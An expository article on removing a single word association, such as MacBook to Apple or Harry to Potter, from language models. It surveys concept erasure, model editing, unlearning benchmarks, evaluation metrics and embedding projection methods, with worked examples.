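# Removing a word association from a language model: concept erasure and targeted editing

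## What a word association is inside a language model

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every word that might come next in a text. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing, and as a result some words raise the probability of others. "Apple" is more likely after "MacBook" than after "laptop", and "Potter" is more likely after "Harry" than after "George". Researchers have several families of techniques for removing such knowledge from a trained model without training a new one, including concept erasure, model editing and machine unlearning. Few of their designers had in mind the narrower task of removing a single link between two words while otherwise preserving the meanings of both.

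People want to remove word associations for several reasons. Some associations carry a bias. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "The CEO believes that", after which a model is more likely to predict "he" than "she", while the reverse is true if "nurse" replaces "CEO". Other associations link a private person's name to details that the person may have a legal right to have deleted. Others let a model reproduce copyrighted characters and plots, or supply dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological agent. Researchers also sometimes remove a piece of information to test whether a model's answers depend on it.

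### From a word to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as vectors (lists of numbers). A model given the opening "The MacBook is a product of" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but a rare name can be split into several, as "Pietro Mennea" is into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For each token, the model looks up one row in a large table called the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's input embedding.

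A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which leaves out some normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes for token $i$

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The vector $x_i^{\ell}$ is the token's hidden state at that layer, and $x_i^{0}$ is its embedding. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each attention "head" computes weights over the current token and the earlier ones, and adds in a weighted mix of their transformed vectors. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time:

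$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\big(W_I^{\ell}(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

Here $W_I$ and $W_F$ are matrices of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the final token, "of", into one output score $s_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

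Since the probabilities sum to one, any edit that lowers "Apple" has to raise something else.

Geva and colleagues studied how a model gets from "Beats Music is owned by" to "Apple". They examined about 1,200 such queries in each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, keeping only those the model answered correctly. In the process they describe, early MLP layers first add information about the subject in general at its last token ("Music"). To measure this, they converted the hidden state at that token directly into vocabulary scores, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half did. For "Chromecast", the top tokens in GPT-J included "HDMI", "Google" and "Android". Next, information from "is owned by" reaches the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers then carry the matching attribute from the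 subject to that position.

Word order matters for removing an association because a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The vector at "MacBook" may therefore already contain a lot of information about "Apple" before the model processes "is a product of", and it will contain the same information if the sentence goes on to discuss keyboards instead.

### One embedding, several senses

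The embedding table has one row per token, whatever the token means in context. "Bank" has the same row whether it means the side of a river or a place to keep money, and "Harry" has the same row for the wizard and the prince. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) compares readers' brain recordings with vectors from the model Llama-3.1-8B. It uses the contrast between the layer-0 vector, which depends only on the word's identity, and the vectors from every later layer, which also take in the preceding text.

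Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed the separation layer by layer in three models. They put words such as "bank", "bear" and "mouse" into pairs of sentences with different meanings and measured the cosine distance between the two hidden states, which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. In GPT-2 Small, the average distance for unrelated meanings was 0.07 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.17 in the late ones. The distance also peaked in the middle layers of the two larger models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The next-word predictions, however, kept moving apart and differed most at the end. Two late vectors can therefore be fairly similar and still lead to quite different continuations, so similarity alone is poor evidence that a model has merged two senses.

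Some of the measured distance may not reflect meaning. In one test sentence, "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", and these models cannot use later words, so "river" cannot affect how they represent "bank". Scott and colleagues ran a control in Llama that compared the same word in reordered sentences ("cat" as chaser and as chased). The distances were much smaller, 0.22 against 0.55 in the middle layers. Word order therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the control does not rule out every effect of having different words before the target word.

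Two other studies support this general picture. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used invented words such as "structalade". When an invented word had two separate meanings, a sentence naming one of them moved the word's vector towards that meaning in the middle layers. An invented word with one broad meaning stayed unspecific. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared the parts of a transformer layer and found that attention was more effective than the others at separating a word's meanings, as one would expect, since attention brings in context.

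So an edit to the embedding of "Harry" affects every Harry, whereas an edit in a later layer can in principle distinguish them, but only if the preceding text indicates which Harry is meant. In "Prince Harry", the word "Prince" does this. In "Harry Potter", the surname comes after "Harry", so when the name opens a document, the hidden state for "Harry" can't reflect which Harry is meant.

### The association as a change in probability

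An association, in the sense needed here, is something one can measure from outside. Call the word whose link is to go the target word, $w$, and the word it should stop calling up the related term, $r$. For a surrounding text $c$ and a comparison word $w_0$,

$$A_c(w \to r) = p(r \mid c, w) - p(r \mid c, w_0)$$

Suppose a model gives "Apple" a probability of 0.60 after "The MacBook is a product of" and 0.05 after "The laptop is a product of". The association in that sentence is the difference, 0.55. Often the association appears through words related to "Apple", such as "macOS" or "Siri", and then $r$ has to stand for a set of words.

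A word association is looser than a fact. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (MacBook, maker, Apple). An association needs no relation, and some components of a language model ignore the relation too. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found attention heads in Pythia-2.8b that extract the same attributes of a subject whatever the prompt is about. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the person. A third group of heads does some of both, and the MLP layers also raise the scores of answers of the right type. The correct answer gets the highest score because it receives all these contributions.

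The phrase "is a product of" makes company names in general more likely, including "Apple". The formula largely cancels this effect by subtracting the result for "laptop" from the result for "MacBook". Because several contributors add up to produce the association, disabling one may leave enough of the others to keep "Apple" as the top prediction. Changing the answer to one question about MacBooks may also leave the model's general tendency to associate them with Apple intact.

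### Where the link is, and which way it runs

No single component of a language model holds all of a word association. Geva and colleagues found that, in the early layers of GPT-2, switching off the MLP updates at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers cut the share of subject-related tokens by about 88 percent. Doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30 percent. But attention heads also store some associations. In 30 percent of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39 percent in GPT-J, at least one head had the pairing of subject and answer encoded in its weights.

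The embeddings also hold some of the link, but how much depends on the measurement. Geva and colleagues read GPT-2's embeddings directly as vocabulary scores and found that, even for a subject's best single token, only about 19 percent of the top 50 words were related to the subject. They note that this method is least reliable in early layers, so the figure may be too low. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, removed subject-specific components from the embeddings of a small set of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and changed nothing else. Averaged over 18 subjects, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell from 84.4 to 45.8 percent, where guessing would give 25. Random noise applied to the same tokens lowered accuracy only to 76.9 percent, so the drop was not just the result of damaging those tokens' embeddings.

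Theoretical work suggests why the location can vary. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings and found that each subject's embedding came to contain all its answers superimposed, and the MLP selected the one that matched the prompt. When they wrote new facts into the embeddings and left the MLP frozen, accuracy was still substantial. When they instead froze the embeddings at random values from the start, the network memorised the pairings in its other weights, though it needed longer vectors. They found a weaker version of the pattern in real language models. A linear readout recovered facts about people from the input embedding with a ranking score of 0.44 (1 would be perfect), against 0.69 at the best later layer. This correlation does not prove that the models use the embedding as the small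 network does.

An association also has a direction. The probability that "MacBook" calls up "Apple" is $p(\text{Apple} \mid \text{MacBook})$, which is a different quantity from $p(\text{MacBook} \mid \text{Apple})$. The laws of probability relate the two, but the predictions of a network trained to predict the next word need not satisfy that relation. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts in one order, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest version produced the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but produced the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. With real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33 percent. Safety training that discourages answers about private individuals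 might account for part of the GPT-4 gap, but not for the same gap in the Llama-1 models, which had no such training.

Some training methods teach both directions, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little sign that they produce a single stored fact that could be removed all at once. In models that could answer both ways, the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a linear classifier detected nothing distinctive about the step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret this as two separate entries, but note that their tests could have missed a nonlinear connection. This mostly helps removal, because it should be possible to stop "MacBook" from evoking "Apple" while the model still completes "Apple sells a laptop called the" correctly. It also means that a test in one direction gives very little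 information about the other.

### Three jobs with one name

Methods described as "erasure" differ in what they remove. In much of the literature, the target is an attribute that runs through many texts, such as gender, rather than a particular word. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines concept erasure as suppressing information about a concept in a representation while preserving as much of the rest as possible. This kind of erasure starts from labelled hidden states, with labels such as "man" or "woman" for the person described. *LEACE* (2023) uses a formula to compute an eraser from such labelled examples, and the eraser then works on unlabelled ones.

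Removing all knowledge of a subject is a different task. Suslik and colleagues describe the aim as a lasting change to the weights that stops the model from reliably producing knowledge about a subject, such as Harry Potter, while preserving its other abilities. The removal succeeds if the model's accuracy on questions about the subject drops to the level of guessing.

Much less has been written about removing a single link between two words. The clearest example comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who used the Backpack, an architecture that gives each word several vectors. They replaced "Apple" with "HP" in the vectors for "MacBook", and the model then wrote about the MacBook alongside HP's computers. They present this as a proof of concept, with sample texts but no measurements.

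Most published methods target an attribute or a whole subject, so anyone who uses one to remove a single association has to justify that use each time. If the attribute is "relates to Apple", an eraser that acts on all hidden states will also remove it from "iPhone". A method that deletes Apple as a subject also removes knowledge of the company's founders and phones, and one that deletes the MacBook removes knowledge of the laptop itself. Even ROME, a 2022 technique for rewriting one stored fact in an MLP layer, substitutes a new answer, which removing an association doesn't require. Restricting such a method to the right word or sentences may well work, but the original experiments don't show that it does.

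The MacBook/Apple and Harry/Potter cases are difficult in different ways. "MacBook" has one dominant meaning, and Apple is close to being part of it. The edited model should still treat a MacBook as a laptop with a screen and a price, and should still connect Apple with the iPhone, but "MacBook" should no longer evoke Apple. "Harry" is a name many people share. It should stop evoking Potter and Hogwarts, while "Prince Harry" must still lead to the Duke of Sussex. Suslik and colleagues report one encouraging pair of replies from an edited Gemma model, which described Prince Harry correctly and asked for more context when asked for the main character in Harry Potter. But they were trying to erase the whole subject of Harry Potter. A model that had lost only the link from "Harry" should still be able to say who teaches potions at Hogwarts.

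## Specifying the link to remove and the senses to keep

An instruction such as "make the model forget that Apple makes the MacBook" doesn't specify whether "Apple" should still lead to "MacBook", or what the model should reply when someone asks who makes the MacBook. Before choosing a method, the person making the edit has to turn the instruction into lists of prompts, with a desired result for each.

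Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, pursue a very similar goal for models that take images as well as text. A photograph of someone should stop calling up a particular private fact, while a permitted written question can still retrieve it. They define an association by behaviour: it exists if the model's output in that context reliably gives the knowledge away. For words, the same goal is

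$$(c, w) \not\to r, \qquad (c', w) \to \text{kept sense}, \qquad (c, w') \to r$$

Here $c'$ is a text that calls for another use of the target word $w$, and $w'$ is a different word that also leads to the related term $r$, as "iPhone" leads to "Apple".

### Six sets of prompts

| Set | MacBook and Apple | Harry and Potter | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompts | "The MacBook is a product of" | "Children queued for the new book about Harry" | Related term no longer favoured |
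| Paraphrases | "The company behind the MacBook is" | "The whole class was reading about Harry" | Related term no longer favoured |
| Reverse direction | "Apple sells a laptop called the" | "The Potters named their son" | Usually unchanged |
| Other senses | "The MacBook comes with a" | "Prince Harry is the Duke of" | Unchanged |
| Related term through other words | "The iPhone is a product of" | "The wizard's parents were James and Lily" | Unchanged |
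| Unrelated text | "Water boils at" | "Water boils at" | Unchanged |

Testing an edit on paraphrases shows whether it works for only one wording. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites an earlier finding that changes ROME made to facts about "cheese" did not carry over to "fromage". The paper also measured this kind of transfer on Llama-3.2-1B. About half the effect of unlearning a fact in English carried over to languages with similar words, and much less carried over to Russian or Portuguese. If people will use the model in several languages, the paraphrases need to cover those languages.

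Whoever specifies the edit needs to decide whether to remove the reverse link too, because researchers who test it tend to treat its survival as a failure. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that most editing methods did badly when the model was asked for the edited fact backwards. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, found the same problem in a benchmark that removes one fact at a time, such as Einstein's Nobel Prize. Their removal score is one minus the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a training method that lowers the probability of an unwanted answer, raised this score in Llama-3-8B from 0.074 to 0.635 on direct questions, but only from 0.096 to 0.209 on reversed ones. The surviving reverse link is a leak if the goal is to delete a private fact, but it is roughly the right result if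 the goal is only to stop "MacBook" from evoking "Apple".

Testing the kept senses shows whether an edit has broken the target word. Suslik and colleagues ran this kind of check by prompting their models with each edited word in a neutral context. Prompts that lead to the related term through other words test for the opposite error, where the edited model avoids "Apple" everywhere.

The model can also use those other words to work out the answer. For example, the maker of a MacBook can be inferred from the facts that a MacBook runs macOS and that Apple makes macOS. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) defines *deep unlearning* as removing a fact so that nobody can infer it from what the model retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested current methods on invented family relationships and biographies, and none could remove even a single fact this thoroughly while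 keeping the model useful. This requirement is probably too strong for a word association, because meeting it would mean removing either knowledge about MacBooks or knowledge about Apple. A workable compromise is to count "macOS" as part of the related term on target prompts and leave the link between "macOS" and Apple alone.

A set of unrelated text misses many of an edit's unwanted effects if the target word never appears in it. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2-medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The paper also tested edited models on questions about similar subjects, with and without a sentence stating the edit in front. In GPT-J edited with ROME, the share of questions on which the correct answer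 scored higher than the inserted one fell from 0.79 to 0.33 when the sentence was added. In the unedited model, it fell less, from 0.83 to 0.63. So some of the unrelated passages should mention a MacBook and then move on to something else.

### Separate prompts for fitting and judging

An edit can succeed on the prompts used to compute it by depending on their exact wording. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found this when they trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about a forbidden topic. The models tended to learn that reply for particular phrasings, and the training often failed when the question was reworded. Dahal and colleagues therefore fitted their edits on direct questions only and held back the paraphrased, reversed and multi-step ones. The same rule applies to kept prompts. If the fitting procedure protects "The MacBook comes with a", a good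 score on that sentence is little evidence that the edit preserved the others.

Choosing settings, such as the strength of an edit, also uses up prompts. Suslik and colleagues wrote 100 questions per subject and used half to choose settings and half for the final test. They also varied the question format, and open questions alone would have made removal by one method, RMU, look nearly complete. RMU trains a model to push its hidden states for unwanted text towards random vectors. After RMU, Gemma answered 7.3 percent of open questions about the erased subjects correctly, down from 52.3 percent. Given four options to choose from, it still got 43.4 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

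### Measuring the change

Write $p$ for the model's probabilities before the edit and $p'$ for those after it. Over a set $T$ of target prompts, the average change in the log-probability of the related term is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T}\big[\log p'(r \mid c) - \log p(r \mid c)\big]$$

If $r$ stands for several words, its probability is the sum of their probabilities. If a word has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

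On kept prompts the aim is for nothing to move, including words nobody thought to check. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for this purpose, which compares the whole next-word distribution before and after:

$$D(c) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid c)}{p'(v \mid c)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It therefore captures changes missed by the scores in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME. Those scores compare only the old answer and the new one, so they miss a jump in "Vatican" after an edit that inserts "Rome". They also don't suit removal, which may have no new answer to compare.

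Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is the easiest measure to explain and the coarsest. In an invented example, an edit lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.40 to 0.02 on a target prompt, and that of "charger" from 0.30 to 0.27 after "The MacBook comes with a". Both words were the model's top choice for their prompts before the edit, but only "charger" still is.

| Measure (natural logarithms) | Target prompt, "Apple" | Kept prompt, "charger" |
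|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Change in log-probability | −3.00 | −0.11 |
| KL divergence, all other words lumped together | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Every row looks good, but the KL figure of 0.002 is only a lower bound, because lumping the other words together hides any shifts in probability among them. Suppose the edit cut the probability of "trackpad" on the kept prompt from 0.25 to 0.05 and spread the difference over the remaining words, except "charger", in proportion to their probabilities. The divergence would be about 0.25, over 100 times larger, while the other rows for "charger" would stay the same.

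Accuracy on the target prompt can also mislead. If the edited model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "Apple", 0.01 to "Dell" and 0.005 to each of two other makers, it still answers "Apple" to a multiple-choice question with those four options.

A comparison word shows whether the edit went too far. If "The laptop is a product of" gives "Apple" a probability of 0.05 both before and after the edit, the association, measured as the "MacBook" probability minus the "laptop" probability, has gone from 0.35 to −0.03. "MacBook" now makes "Apple" less likely than "laptop" does, so the edit has suppressed "Apple" after "MacBook" rather than removing the link.

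### What should fill the gap

The specification also has to state where the 0.38 of probability that "Apple" lost should go. It can name a replacement, as Hewitt and colleagues did with "HP". It can also ask for a generic answer such as "a computer company", a refusal, or the base rate, which is what the model would predict for an ordinary laptop. *Position* (2026), a paper about the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that refusing a question, making a string less likely and overwriting an answer are different aims that need different tests.

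A broken model can meet a specification that asks only for a low probability. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows a model that, after gradient ascent (training that deliberately increases the model's error on unwanted text), answered everything with "always always always" and still got perfect forgetting scores. Models that remain fluent tend to make something up. On two of the three sets of facts tested in *REDaCT* (2026), three training methods produced models that invented details in over 92 percent of the answers that did not leak the original. Li and colleagues call this *hallucinated re-association* and count it as a failure. Gu and colleagues similarly object to deliberate substitutes, because a plausible falsehood misleads a reader more than "I don't know" does.

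Refusals have problems of their own. In the *REDaCT* tests, a method trained specifically to say "I don't know" did so for 74, 13 and 42 percent of questions on the three sets. Refusals can also spread to neighbouring topics. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model towards the reply "No idea" and then asked 4,000 versions of questions close to the forgotten subjects. It refused or broke down on 4.2 percent overall, but on 9 percent of those near the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. And a refusal may only cover up knowledge that the model still has. Gu and colleagues found a method with a high refusal rate whose models still did well on multiple-choice questions. They suggest asking again and reporting

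$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{questions refused both times}}{\text{questions refused the first time}}$$

For a word association, the base rate is the most natural choice in ordinary prose, because a story that begins "She opened her MacBook and" shouldn't continue with a refusal. It also comes close to the aim in *Breaking Chains* (2024), that a model should behave as if it had never trained on the removed data. But it works badly for the direct question "Who makes the MacBook?", because the most likely maker of an ordinary laptop might be Dell, and the model would then give a false answer. It is therefore sensible to specify the base rate for running text and an admission of ignorance for direct questions, and to test the two separately.

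### Node unlearning and edge unlearning

Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, offer a more exact vocabulary for what to remove. They treat a model's knowledge as a graph. In a triplet such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort), the subject and object are nodes and the relation is the edge between them. A concept is then the set $U$ of all triplets in which the target entity appears as subject or object. If $g$ is a function that extracts triplets from text, forgetting the concept means that for every prompt $x$ and every triplet $k$ in $U$,

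$$k \notin g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; k \notin g\big(x \,\Vert\, \mathrm{LLM}(x)\big)$$

where $\Vert$ joins the prompt to the model's reply. Unless the prompt already contains the fact, the prompt and reply together must not express it. Answering "Who defeated Voldemort?" with "Harry Potter" breaks the rule.

Nobody can check every prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues test two narrower requirements. In *node unlearning*, the prompt gives facts about the entity without its name, and the model must not produce the name. In *edge unlearning*, the prompt gives the name and a relation, and the model must not produce the matching attribute, such as "Hogwarts" for where Harry Potter studied.

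Node unlearning is wrong for the MacBook case because it would stop the model from naming the MacBook when given a description of one. Edge unlearning works in the right direction, from "MacBook" to "Apple", but it also removes every other attribute of the MacBook, such as its keyboard and price. To remove only the link to "Apple", one would have to restrict $U$ to the triplets that join the two terms, which Yamashita and colleagues did not test. Those triplets would still not cover the looser tendency of "MacBook" to make "Apple" more likely in sentences that state no relation between them.

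Their experiments removed 30 real people, one at a time, from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method prompts the model to generate triplets and descriptive sentences about the person, then trains against both. They scored only questions that the original model had answered correctly. In Mistral, accuracy on the target person fell to zero for both names and attributes. Accuracy on other people stayed at 69.8 percent for names and 84.0 percent for attributes, compared with 9.3 and 12.4 percent when they applied gradient ascent to Wikipedia text. The zeros are less impressive than they look because training stopped at the first checkpoint where both scores reached zero. The retention scores cover other people, so they can't show whether one attribute of a person could be removed while the rest stayed.

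In the same study, training Mistral on the triplets alone cut attribute accuracy to 23.9 percent but left name accuracy at 80.1 percent, so an edit can weaken one direction of a link without removing the other. Listing the relation types in advance raised the share of a person's known facts that the method found from 38 to 88 percent. This fuller specification also made the edit more selective. In Llama, accuracy on other people's attributes rose from 70.3 to 85.7 percent.

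### Pairing the use to lose with the use to keep

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a benchmark around a demand that ordinary forgetting tests leave out: a model should lose the harmful uses of a concept and keep the legitimate ones. It has 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and encryption. Each pair consists of a harmful response from GPT-3.5 and a benign one on the same concept from GPT-5. For each concept, another model grades the answers to matching questions, and

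$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness on benign questions} - \text{harmfulness on harmful questions}$$

Kale and Harris trained four models on both halves, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best method, RMU, reached a separation of 0.31, compared with 0.62 for a model trained only on the benign half. Testing both halves matters because a test of the harmful half alone would have ranked gradient ascent first in the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-3B. It reduced harmfulness to 0.07, the best result of the four methods, but helpfulness also fell to 0.08, which left a separation of 0.01.

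The benchmark may make the task look easier than it is. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 write differently, so a model could distinguish the halves by style, and the questions closely follow the training texts. Harmful intent is also a broader distinction than a word sense. But the design transfers well. A test for "Harry" could pair each sentence in which the name should stop evoking Potter with one of similar length and style in which it means someone else, and report both scores and their difference.

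Which concepts separated well depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in Qwen-2.5-3B, but among the three worst for all four in Llama. A good result for "MacBook" in one model is therefore only weak evidence that "Harry" will separate well, or even that "MacBook" will in another model.

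## Removing the link from the word's own vectors

The most direct way to weaken the link from "MacBook" to "Apple" is to change the vector for "MacBook". Suppose a model has a vector $w$ for the target word and a vector $r$ for the related term, and a large dot product between two vectors means that the words go together. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat r$, and $w \cdot \hat r$ is then the component of the target word along the related term. Projection subtracts this component:

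$$w' = w - (w \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

The dot product of $w'$ with $r$ is exactly zero. The edit needs no training and changes only one word's vector, so "iPhone" keeps its link to Apple.

However, words worth keeping often point partly in the same direction as $r$. For a term with vector $k$,

$$w' \cdot k = w \cdot k - (w \cdot \hat r)(\hat r \cdot k)$$

If "MacBook" has a component of 2 along $\hat r$ and "keyboard" has a component of 0.6, the edit lowers their dot product by 1.2. If a model used these dot products as its output scores, "keyboard" would become about 70 percent less likely relative to a word with no component along $\hat r$, because $e^{-1.2}$ is 0.30. Every method that separates overlapping directions has some side effect of this kind.

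Projection can also take away too much of the link itself. An ordinary laptop has some connection with Apple, so the vector for "laptop", $w_0$, might have a component of 0.5. To match that base rate, one can subtract only the excess:

$$w' = w - \big((w - w_0) \cdot \hat r\big)\,\hat r$$

"MacBook" then keeps a component of 0.5, and "keyboard" loses 0.9 instead of 1.2.

### Gender in word embeddings

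Projection became well known as a way to reduce gender bias in word embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* from an analogy they got by adding and subtracting vectors trained on Google News.

The method first computed the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and took the direction that explained most of the variation among them as the gender direction. It then subtracted each neutral word's component along that direction and rescaled the result to length 1. This step requires a list of words to leave unchanged, such as "queen" and "brother". The researchers chose 218 of these by hand from dictionary definitions and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. The last step made the vectors for pairs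 such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except for gender, so that "babysit" was equally close to both.

The edit reduced the share of the top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" that crowd workers judged to be stereotyped from 19 percent to 6 percent. Scores on three standard tests of word vectors changed by no more than 0.4 points, but such general scores reveal little about the loss of a single sense of a word. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the last step can cause such a loss. "To grandfather a regulation" means to exempt existing cases from it, and "grandmother" has no such use, so a model should not treat the two words as interchangeable there.

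The bias was also easy to recover. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and used an algorithm to sort their edited vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, down from 99.9 percent before the edit. They also trained a classifier to predict the original bias, using 1,000 biased words, and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 88.9 percent accurate on the edited vectors and 98.3 percent on the originals. The classifier was more accurate on vectors from a second method, which is meant to confine gender to one coordinate during training, than on the edited vectors.

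The explanation is that "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". If two words $w$ and $v$ both lose their component along a gender direction $g$, their dot product before rescaling becomes

$$w' \cdot v' = w \cdot v - (w \cdot g)(v \cdot g)$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 327 occupation words had an average gender component of 0.08, ignoring sign. Removing components of that size from two words would lower their dot product by only 0.0064, so words that were close before the edit stay close. They called this problem indirect bias. They attributed 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender, and their edit did move "receptionist" down the list of occupations closest to "softball". Gonen and Goldberg showed that much of the gender-based similarity between other words remained.

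A "MacBook" vector with its Apple component removed would probably still lie close to "iPad" and "macOS", which are also associated with Apple. Later parts of a model that rely on similarity could use those neighbours to restore the link. The gender results may overstate this risk, since Gonen and Goldberg chose the most biased words, where the signal is strongest. They also showed only that the vectors still contain the information, not that a system using them would act on it.

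### Making two concepts perpendicular

Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *OSCaR*, have the opposite complaint about projection, that it removes too much. They used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A matriarch sold a watch", the model assigned a probability of 97 percent to the conclusion that a woman sold a watch. After projection removed the gender direction, the probability was 16 percent. Their alternative, Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification, keeps both concepts and makes their directions perpendicular. It works as follows:

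1. Find a unit vector for each concept. In the experiments, $v_1$ is the main direction among a short list of occupations, and $v_2$ comes from "he" and "she".
2. Split every word vector into the part that lies in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ and the part outside it. Leave the outside part alone.
3. If the angle between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is $\theta'$, rotate $v_2$ by $\theta = 90^\circ - \theta'$, so that it ends up perpendicular to $v_1$. Leave $v_1$ where it is.
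4. Rotate the in-plane part of every other word by a share of $\theta$ that depends on its angle $\phi$ from $v_1$:

$$\theta_x = \begin{cases} \theta\,\dfrac{\phi}{\theta'} & \text{if } \phi \le \theta' \\[2ex] \theta\,\dfrac{180^\circ - \phi}{180^\circ - \theta'} & \text{if } \phi > \theta' \end{cases}$$

This formula applies to the half of the plane that contains $v_2$. A vector in the other half rotates by the same angle as its negative.

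For example, suppose the two concepts are 60 degrees apart. A word along $v_2$ rotates by 30 degrees. A word halfway between the two concepts rotates by 15 degrees, from 30 to 45 degrees away from $v_1$, and a word at 120 degrees moves to 135. Words close to $v_1$ hardly move.

Dev and colleagues compared the method with single projection and with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the projection 35 times, each time removing whatever gender signal a new classifier finds. The table gives results for GloVe, another set of vectors with one per word. The bias score measures how strongly occupations lean towards "he" or "she". The other columns give the percentage of sentence pairs that a model using the vectors judged correctly. In the neutral pairs, a doctor buys a bagel in one sentence and a woman or a man buys one in the other, so neither sentence proves or disproves the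 other. The last two columns test the valid inferences that a lady is a woman and that she is not a man.

| Method | Occupation bias (0 is best) | Neutral pairs | Lady is a woman | Lady is not a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.768 | 29.6 | 96.7 | 88.8 |
| Projection | 0.618 | 39.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| INLP | 0.495 | 53.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 |
| OSCaR | 0.235 | 41.4 | 91.1 | 75.9 |

OSCaR was better than single projection in every column, but it still lost almost 13 points on the last test. INLP did much better on the neutral pairs and much worse on the valid inferences, so the choice between them depends on which error matters more. The team also edited the input embeddings of RoBERTa, a transformer, and then fine-tuned the whole model. Accuracy on neutral pairs rose from 32.1 to 58.8 percent with OSCaR and to 41.8 percent with projection, and neither method reduced accuracy on the valid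 inferences. Because fine-tuning could change every weight after the edit, this result doesn't show how the edit would affect a finished model.

A word can still be associated with two concepts after OSCaR makes them perpendicular. *VERB* (2021), which describes a tool for visualising these methods, notes that OSCaR separates the concepts as wholes but does not remove every possible association between words that align with them. In the example above, the word that ends up at 45 degrees is still equally associated with both concepts.

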